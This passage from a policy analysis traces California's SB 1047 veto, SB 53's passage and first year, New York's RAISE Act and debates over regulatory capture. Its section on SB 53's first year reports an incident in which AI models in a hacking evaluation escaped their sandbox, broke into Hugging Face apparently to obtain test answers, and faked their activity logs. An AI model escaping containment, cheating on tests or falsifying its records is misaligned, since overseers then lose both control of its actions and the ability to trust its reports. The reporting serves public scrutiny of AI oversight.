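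The big developers disagreed about the bill. The Signal (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, lobbied for it. Anthropic told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. Meta had more reason for concern because it published models for others to download and could not withdraw them afterward. So the amendments won over at most one developer, and the trade associations stayed opposed.

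Several prominent Democrats in Congress joined the opposition. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, led the group and that Wiener was interested in succeeding her. The group also included Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, opposed the bill too. Its supporters included some of the scientists who pioneered modern AI, unions of ironworkers and service employees, and Hollywood celebrities who urged Newsom to sign.

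The list of organizations is a poor guide to either side's strength, because it counts a tiny startup the same as a union and includes the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce on both sides. It does show that the contest changed from a few trade associations facing the coalition that had prepared the bill in April to organized groups active on both sides by August. That is closer to Wilson's interest-group politics than to his entrepreneurial politics.

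### Lobbying money and access

From July through September 2024, Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California, more than any other organization. It had never before spent more than $1.3 million in a quarter. The timing invites the conclusion that Google spent the money to kill SB 1047, but CalMatters (2024), using state filings, found that most of it went to a different fight. Google gave the California Taxpayers Association $2.75 million and a trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, another $7 million. Both ran advertisements against bills that would have made tech companies pay for journalism. That leaves

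$10.7 million − $7 million − $2.75 million = $0.95 million

for everything else. Google's filing listed more than 30 bills, without saying how much it had spent on each. Amazon spent about $918,000 in the quarter and Meta nearly $366,000, and both also had a stake in the journalism bills. CalMatters (2024) put the total for all lobbying of California's government in those three months at nearly $168 million.

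Wiener himself told CalMatters that Google's lobbying in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that much of the company's effort was online. On September 13, with the bill on Newsom's desk, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted, and Newsom was not among the recipients, so the donations are weak evidence that Google's money influenced the veto, though such gifts may earn goodwill for later bills.

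Access to the governor may have mattered more than the total spent. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a journalist's highly critical account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, reports that the firm, which had $43 billion under management, hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The firm also urged voters to lobby against the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticize it. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had argued that the bill would discourage investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. After the veto, Fortune (2024) described the campaign of Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, as a "winning crusade". Casado acknowledged that he was biased as an investor and said he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead on regulation.

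Such a hire makes sense for an opponent who has already lost in the legislature. Defeating the bill in the Assembly would have required changing at least eight of the 48 votes in favor, while a veto required persuading only Newsom, who may already have been leaning toward one. The firm hired someone with access to him, but that does not show what the person told Newsom or whether it affected his decision.

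### Newsom's veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's design but agreed with much of the case for regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He also rejected the view that California had no role in matters of national security.

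Newsom's first objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more dangerous, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. This was a real weakness. Suppose a model costs $160 million to train, and the cost of training an equally capable one halves every year. A year later, a competitor could match it for $80 million and have no duties under the bill. The state agency could have lowered the threshold for the number of operations used in training, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum.

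But this argument supports covering more models, and the veto left even the largest ones uncovered. Wider coverage would also have imposed duties on some of the startups opponents said they were protecting. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can miss some dangerous models while asking too much of the developers it does cover. Newsom did not say which requirements he would have removed.

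His second objection was that the bill ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The policy analyst Dean Ball has made a fuller case against rules that target models instead of their uses. Under SB 1047, though, size decided only which developers had to assess their models, and the precautions they then had to take depended on the risk. A general-purpose model also has no single setting, since it might summarize one person's email and help another plan a cyberattack. A rule about proper use is unlikely to stop the attacker. The objection is more persuasive as a point about responsibility, because a developer can't foresee everything that other people will do with its model.

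Newsom's third complaint was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He did not define the phrase or say what findings would justify a particular threshold, though he did cite work on AI risks by the federal AI Safety Institute and California agencies. Hardly any covered models existed, so there could be no record of how often they caused mass casualties. But developers could test their models' capabilities, and the bill would have required them to do so and keep the results, which would have provided some of the evidence Newsom said was missing.

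The blogger Zvi, who supported the bill, found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's demand for safety protocols. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, he noted that the bill's main effect would have been to make the developers of expensive models write such protocols and follow them. This is a fair criticism of the veto message, though a governor can want safety protocols and still dislike the liability and audits that this bill attached to them.

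Newsom missed at least one flaw in the drafting. The bill required developers to take precautions against misuse of modified copies of their models, but its definition of a modified copy, read literally, left out fine-tuned copies if the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. That would exclude most fine-tuning, including cheap removal of a model's safeguards. The legislature could have corrected this with a short amendment, so the flaw hardly justifies a veto, but it suggests that the late changes had not had enough scrutiny.

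### Rival explanations

The argument that lobbying caused the veto rests mainly on where the bill failed. Opponents lost nine votes in the legislature but won at the last step, where Newsom alone decided and they had hired someone who knew him well. Newsom's second objection also resembles the Chamber of Commerce coalition's complaint that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The chamber's president thanked him for the veto the day he issued it (CalChamber 2024).

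An innocent explanation for the resemblance is that Newsom heard the argument and believed it. Independent critics had also attacked the bill, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to help develop safeguards, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. He did not adopt the industry's whole case. The coalition wanted California to follow federal guidance, but he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month.

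Fear of losing the tech industry and the tax revenue it brings could have influenced Newsom even without lobbying. California relies heavily on income taxes from high earners, many of whom are paid partly in technology stock, and the Legislative Analyst's Office was forecasting deficits in the tens of billions of dollars over several years. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Kovacevich predicted a veto for the same reason, saying Newsom saw the tech industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy.

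This explanation has several problems. Legislators faced the same deficit and still passed the bill, although a governor takes more of the blame for a budget crisis. The bill did not exempt developers based in other states, so moving headquarters would not obviously have freed a company from it, though investors might still have reacted badly. Newsom never mentioned taxes in his veto message, and there is no public estimate of how much revenue the bill would have cost the state.

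There is less evidence that Newsom's ambitions explain the veto. Many people expected him to run for president, and a candidate would want technology donors and would not want to be known for driving away AI companies. Opposition to the bill from Pelosi and other Democrats also made a veto safer within his party. But a presidential candidate could also have gained from standing up to Silicon Valley, especially as the bill's supporters had polls showing that voters liked it. Ambition alone doesn't explain much if it could have led him to sign the bill just as easily. It is a more plausible explanation when combined with how much each group cared about the bill, since few voters were likely to punish Newsom over it, while many donors and executives would remember it.

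Uncertainty about the technology supports Schuck's objection to Wilson's scheme. Distinguished researchers disagreed about whether covered models would be dangerous, and nobody could measure how much a safety protocol would reduce the risk. A governor might sincerely prefer to wait under such conditions, but uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. Acting early may be sensible if a critical harm is possible and safety testing costs little compared with training, and Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a disaster. Uncertainty does, however, explain how lobbying could work, because when experts disagree, an official can adopt the industry's preferred view without denying any established fact.

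The explanation with the most direct support is the bill's defects, some of which Newsom described in writing. But a governor's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of his motives, since he would be unlikely to cite donors or his career. His conduct before the veto would be better evidence. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom's office offered none, that would suggest he was not trying to save the bill, though it would not show why.

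The veto probably had several of these causes. Newsom was already protective of the technology industry, and the late opposition, especially from members of his own party, made a veto politically easy. The bill's real weaknesses also gave him respectable grounds for one. It is unclear from the evidence whether he would have signed the bill if Andreessen Horowitz and the others had stayed out of it.

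For the same reason, the veto alone cannot prove regulatory capture. Suppose an observer at first thinks it equally likely that the governor puts the industry's interests first and that he judges bills on their merits. Suppose also that a captured governor would veto this bill 90 percent of the time, and that an independent one, seeing its defects, would do so 60 percent of the time. After the veto, the probability that he is captured is

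(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that industry had captured the governor, and that a captured governor would veto the bill 90 percent of the time and an independent one 60 percent. The veto should then raise the observer's estimate to 60 percent. If an independent governor would have vetoed the bill only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 90 percent. Much therefore depends on how bad the bill was, which its supporters and opponents dispute. A better test would be a bill that kept binding safety duties and answered the objections in Newsom's message, because a captured governor would still veto it but an independent one would sign it.

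## Why did SB 53 become law a year later?

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. In SB 53, he dropped the duties that the industry had fought hardest and based the rest on a report that Newsom had commissioned. The new law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but it sets no standard for how safe their models must be. Newsom might well have signed it whether he judged bills on their merits or put the industry first. His signature therefore reveals little about his motives, and the changes Wiener made are more informative.

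### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They issued a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* quotes their finding that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even between the two versions.

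The group's slogan was "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions. In return they must disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and government bodies can check their claims. The staff analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the report's main recommendations:

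- Developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them. The experts cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protection should go beyond illegal acts, because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.
- Officials should be able to change the thresholds that decide who is covered, and even the type of threshold.

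The report also stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety work, but it did not endorse any bill.

Disclosure partly answers Schuck's question about what happens when nobody knows a rule's costs and benefits. A legislature may adopt useless precautions if it acts early, or act too late if it waits. A disclosure law costs little and produces evidence that later legislators can use. The approach works only if companies look hard for dangers and describe them honestly, so the "verify" half matters.

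The report was also politically useful to Wiener. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and he would now have found it awkward to reject a bill that was based on the advice of experts he had chosen.

### Wiener's redrafting

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on May 28. That vote is weak evidence of support for regulating AI developers, because the bill did not yet contain its main duties. Wiener added them on July 9, three weeks after the final report, including a requirement that the largest companies publish their safety protocols (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

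He narrowed the bill again on September 5, about a week before the final votes. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns". Among the changes they listed were these:

- Wiener removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030.
- He raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million a year.
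- He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust who is covered. The Department of Technology will instead make recommendations to the legislature.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Companies no longer had to report some kinds of incident unless harm resulted.
- Companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models they use internally, instead of publishing them.
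- Cities and counties could not adopt their own rules for frontier models.

The Assembly passed the bill on September 12. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) recorded a 45–7 vote before the full roll call was available, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor. The higher figure is probably final, since Assembly members can add their votes after the first count. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

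SB 1047 had won the comparable Senate vote 30–9, so the much milder SB 53 did no better among senators, though it won 11 more votes in the Assembly. Wiener most needed to persuade Newsom, since legislators had not been the obstacle in 2024.

### How the two bills differ

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
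| **Harms in view** | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Not required |
| **Audits** | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; the company describes how it uses outside evaluators |
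| **Incident reports** | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Liability for harm** | Attorney general could sue for damages over violations | No new liability for harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, whether or not harm follows |
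| **Whistleblowers** | Employees who report violations or critical risks | Employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks; not contractors |
| **CalCompute** | Consortium to plan a public computing cluster | The same |

A developer below the revenue threshold must report critical incidents but has to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model.

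SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a safety framework. A company must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them, and the attorney general can sue if it fails to do what it described. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is harder to catch in a violation than one that promises a particular test before every release.

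SB 53 also changed when penalties apply and how large they can be. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows fines before anything goes wrong, but caps them at $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If following its own framework would delay a company's product by a month and cost it $50 million in sales, the maximum fine for one violation would be a fiftieth of that loss. Deterrence would then depend on the attorney general finding many violations or on the company fearing the publicity.

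SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than Newsom's signing announcement might suggest. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) criticized late amendments that limited who qualifies. California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report violations of any law, may still protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports that a company violated its safety framework. But that law gives less help to someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is the gap the working group had wanted to close.

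### Who supported and opposed the bill

SB 1047 ended with about 160 registered opponents. The Assembly committee's list for SB 53, dated September 11, 2025, has nine opponents, all business or trade associations, and more than 50 supporters. The startups that signed letters against SB 1047 are not on the list.

The revenue threshold does not fully explain this, because SB 1047 would also have exempted nearly all of these startups. Many of them had opposed that bill because they feared losing access to open models. In SB 53, Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement and the added liability for harm, which gave a developer like Meta much less reason to withhold a model.

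News reports conflict on the large companies' positions on SB 53. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Neither company, nor Google, appears among the registered opponents on September 9 or September 11. The companies' own statements make their positions look more complicated.

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 before the final vote | After the vote |
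|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Benefits probably outweighed costs, but uncertain | Registered in support by September 11, 2025 | Praised the law when Newsom signed it |
| **OpenAI** | Lobbied against it | August 11, 2025: asked Newsom to align state rules with national and international ones; no registered position | August 2026: asked California for more regulation |
| **Meta** | Lobbied against it | No registered position | September 29, 2025: called the law "a positive step" |
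| **California Chamber of Commerce and allied associations** | Opposed | September 11, 2025: opposed unless amended | Still opposed at the signing |

Anthropic's letter of support describes a provision for confidential summaries about internally used models. Wiener had introduced that provision on September 5, so the company knew about the weakened bill when it wrote the letter. Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

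OpenAI objected more to separate state rules than to particular duties. In a public statement on August 12, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation without improving safety. In a letter the day before, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), it had asked California to accept compliance with other governments' frameworks. According to PYMNTS, these included the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI had said it would sign. SB 53 partly met this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules, though not European ones, that are at least as strict as the state's.

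Meta's statement, quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, came only once the law was certain. Companies often welcome laws they could not stop, so the statement doesn't show what Meta's lobbyists had said in private. A company that doesn't register a position isn't necessarily neutral either, because it can leave the opposition to its trade association. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which Google had funded heavily in 2024, signed the joint letter against SB 53.

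In their joint letter, the associations argued that the bill should cover dangerous models whatever the size of the company. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence and quoted the working group's caution against thresholds based on a company's characteristics. The argument was reasonable, and close to one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It was also convenient for the associations, because extending the main duties to small developers would probably have brought the startups back into opposition. The associations also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and for no special whistleblower rules for AI, but they got neither.

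Five other business and trade associations opposed the bill outright, including Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. After the signing, the Leadership Group's chief executive promised to work with officials to keep new rules from imposing "undue burdens".

### Who got what they wanted?

Supporters can fairly call SB 53 a victory for the public. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and its duties are binding. It passed over the objections of the state's main business lobbies. Unions, children's groups and AI safety organizations supported it, and two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the University of California also backed the bill, which gives labor organizations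 three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute consortium and gives university and other research institutions four. Seats like these are a small, concentrated benefit that gives organized groups a reason to support a bill whose main benefit is diffuse.

The victory over the industry looks smaller because SB 53 placed only light burdens on companies. Anthropic told legislators that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and Wiener's press release described the bill as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 passed without any accident or scandal, but this doesn't refute Wilson's and Culpepper's theories, as it would have if the law had placed heavy burdens on a few firms.

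Making a voluntary promise compulsory still has value, because companies can abandon voluntary promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Under SB 53, a large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any materially changed version within 30 days and justify the change, which makes the weakening harder to hide.

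Critics thought the industry had shaped the law. KQED's headline described the bill as tailored to the industry's tastes, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying had weakened it. The September amendments also moved the bill away from the experts' report, which would be surprising if Wiener had simply been following its advice. He removed the audits, which the Assembly committee's staff thought matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. He also removed the attorney general's power to update thresholds and raised a revenue threshold of the kind the experts had warned against. Each change reduced either the duties or the number of companies subject to them. The report explains why SB 53 was a transparency bill, but opposition explains the September cuts better.

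The opponents' influence had limits, though. They did not want the state to pass this law, at least in the form it took, and its $500 million revenue threshold went against their stated position. The law also gives companies no set time to correct violations before facing penalties, which an industry writing its own rules would have included. The opponents' continued opposition is weaker evidence of limited influence than it seems, however, because trade associations lose little by asking for one more concession.

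The best-supported explanation is that Wiener accepted a less stringent bill to get Newsom's signature. He told KQED he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". As Cameron's theory predicts, the concessions neutralized some opponents and strengthened one ally. Wilson expected compromise to make a bill lose its moral appeal, but the organized supporters stayed. The law also costs the state less than SB 1047 would have. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on it, compared with at least $5 million for the agency Wiener had first proposed.

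It is harder to judge whether Wiener conceded too much. The trade associations opposed the bill before and after the September amendments, so the amendments did little to win them over. Wiener gave up audits unnecessarily if Newsom would have signed the July version, but not if the governor's staff had insisted on the cuts. Neither man has said publicly which provisions Newsom would have refused.

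### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its effect on what companies publish is hard to isolate. Anthropic already had a written safety policy and published long reports with its models, and it says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. A developer can meet the law's transparency report requirement by including the required information in such a report. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

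Outsiders cannot count the incident reports either, because companies submit them confidentially and the law exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters noted that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary until 2027. In its first year, the law has therefore given the public little of the evidence it was meant to generate.

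The first serious test came that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to be isolated, but they found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their environment to outside software, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the hacking test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced days later that its models were responsible.

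OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53, according to the state. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
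3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The models had escaped their developer's control, but nobody was hurt, so the third category did not apply. This gap may partly result from the September amendments, which limited some categories to incidents that caused harm.

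The argument under the fourth category is stronger. The committee's summary describes an exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, though KQED reported that the law excludes that kind of test. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor would still have to show that the faking materially increased the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. That would be difficult because the models' immediate aim was to cheat on a test.

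The investigation also showed what the missing audits might have added. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood examine the incident, limited their review to 18 days of activity, and had them agree not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and to measures against such losses of control. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident itself, which is plausible but untested. An annual audit could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers did not know about.

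Attorney General Rob Bonta has begun to act. In February 2026 he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), though his case against xAI concerned sexualized images, not SB 53. He later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes an inquiry into incidents involving the company's models, along with wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California laws. A subpoena demands information, so it does not establish that OpenAI broke SB 53 or any other law.

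The incident also changed what politicians and companies would support. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported OpenAI's new position on August 25. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, "kill switches" and broader incident reporting. The bill he vetoed two years earlier had included the shutdown capability and the audits. This is roughly what Wilson and Culpepper would expect after an alarming event, though recommendations do not yet impose legal duties.

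California has also enacted two laws about auditors (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require people who audit AI systems to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Moses concluded in November 2026 that, for now, SB 53 was the only one of these laws with much effect.

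### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who later ran for Congress, wrote the bill, which was inspired by SB 1047. The version the legislature passed was considerably stricter than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

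RAISE was narrower in other respects. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that RAISE counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's conduct, that conduct was a substantial factor in it, and the developer could not reasonably have prevented it. RAISE defined a large developer by spending of more than $100 million on computing power instead of by revenue. A new company that had spent $200 million on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under RAISE but would not have been subject to SB 53's main duties.

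A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the legislature as a condition of signing a bill. Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025 and brought RAISE much closer to California's law. Her changes removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended bill kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and added an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It is somewhat stricter than SB 53 on reporting and repeat violations, but it also relies on companies to publish and follow their own safety plans.

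In both states, the legislature passed a bill that limited what companies could release, and the governor's decision led to a law without that limit. The bargain took longer in California because Newsom could only sign or veto the bill, so Wiener had to pass a second one. Hochul could settle the changes in six months. Both cases support the prediction that opponents do best at a single veto point, but they are not independent. When Hochul signed, SB 53 had been law for more than two months, so she could draw on a text that a Democratic governor and at least two large AI companies had already accepted.

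Illinois has since adopted a law of the same type. All three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Once a large state has such a law, governors elsewhere can present a matching law as keeping the rules consistent. The sponsor of a stricter bill then has to answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws as well as objections to the stricter rules themselves.

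## Can regulation serve the AI companies it regulates?

Anthropic asked California to pass SB 53 even though the law's main duties would fall on Anthropic and a few other large companies. A company may do this because it thinks the public needs protection, but it may also expect to profit. Stigler thought industries often sought regulation to keep out new competitors, and an AI company could also benefit in other ways.

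Regulation can keep out competitors because many compliance costs are fixed. Lawyers and safety paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $1 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, and 20 percent for one with $5 million. If the rule drives away enough competitors to bring the large company more than $1 million a year in extra profit, that company gains from it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

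A company can also gain from regulation without driving out competitors. If 20 states each required different paperwork costing $500,000, a company that sold in all of them would pay $10 million. It would save $7 million if a single federal rule costing $3 million replaced the state rules. Accepting a light law may also help a company avoid a heavier one. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that some AI companies get involved in regulation because they expect costlier rules if they stay out. Suppose a company sees a 30 percent chance of a law that would cost it $100 million, for an expected cost of $30 million. If accepting a $5 million law cuts that chance to 10 percent, the company's total expected cost falls to $15 million, including the $5 million.

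Finally, a company that already takes precautions may want its rivals to take them too. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge (Ticong 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, a mathematical study of companies that build AI models and companies that adapt them for particular uses, found that well-aimed rules for both groups could leave both better off. Weak rules aimed mainly at companies that adapt models could lead to less spending on safety than no rules at all. The model is highly simplified, but it gives one reason companies might support a rule that keeps nobody out of the market.

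### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, many of which he considered needlessly expensive. He expected to teach the regulators some economics. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalled that many of them already knew quite a bit, and that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules.

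He explained this using laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not have to cooperate. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to win the ban. A legislator could hardly defend the law as a favor to bootleggers, but could defend it by citing the Baptists.

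Yandle thought regulators went along because a uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves them few decisions to get wrong. Uniform rules can also favor whoever already meets them. Yandle's oldest example is a provision of Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to have the dimensions London's weavers used. Buyers may have benefited from a standard size, but only weavers outside London had to change their cloth.

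Support from both Baptists and bootleggers does not make a law bad, since closing bars on Sundays might reduce drinking as well as enrich bootleggers. A better sign of the bootleggers' influence is a provision that helps them and does nothing for the Baptists' cause. In an AI safety law, an exemption for every model already on the market, however dangerous, would be such a provision.

### Andreessen and Sacks

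In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He cast people who sincerely feared the technology as the Baptists, and chief executives who stood to profit from regulation as the bootleggers. He argued that these executives would make more money if the rules created a cartel of government-approved companies, protected from startups and open-source models. He described the Baptists as naive and said the bootleggers usually get what they want.

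The timing made the accusation plausible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives had testified before Congress in May 2023, and many of them went on to call for regulation, according to Confino (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*. But when Confino asked which "big companies" Andreessen meant, a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples. Andreessen also had his own interests, since his firm invests in startups and he sat on the board of Meta, which published open models.

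Andreessen's main historical evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He argued that the big banks had co-opted it, because the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 were much larger by 2023. Their growth could have had many other causes, though, and it doesn't show that they wanted the law. Andreessen also suggested that people paid by universities or activist groups to warn about AI are probably bootleggers themselves. This stretches Yandle's idea a long way, because Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law and a researcher's salary doesn't depend on keeping startups out of the market.

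On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to a post by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

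In a longer reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that SB 53 was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He preferred a federal standard to state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

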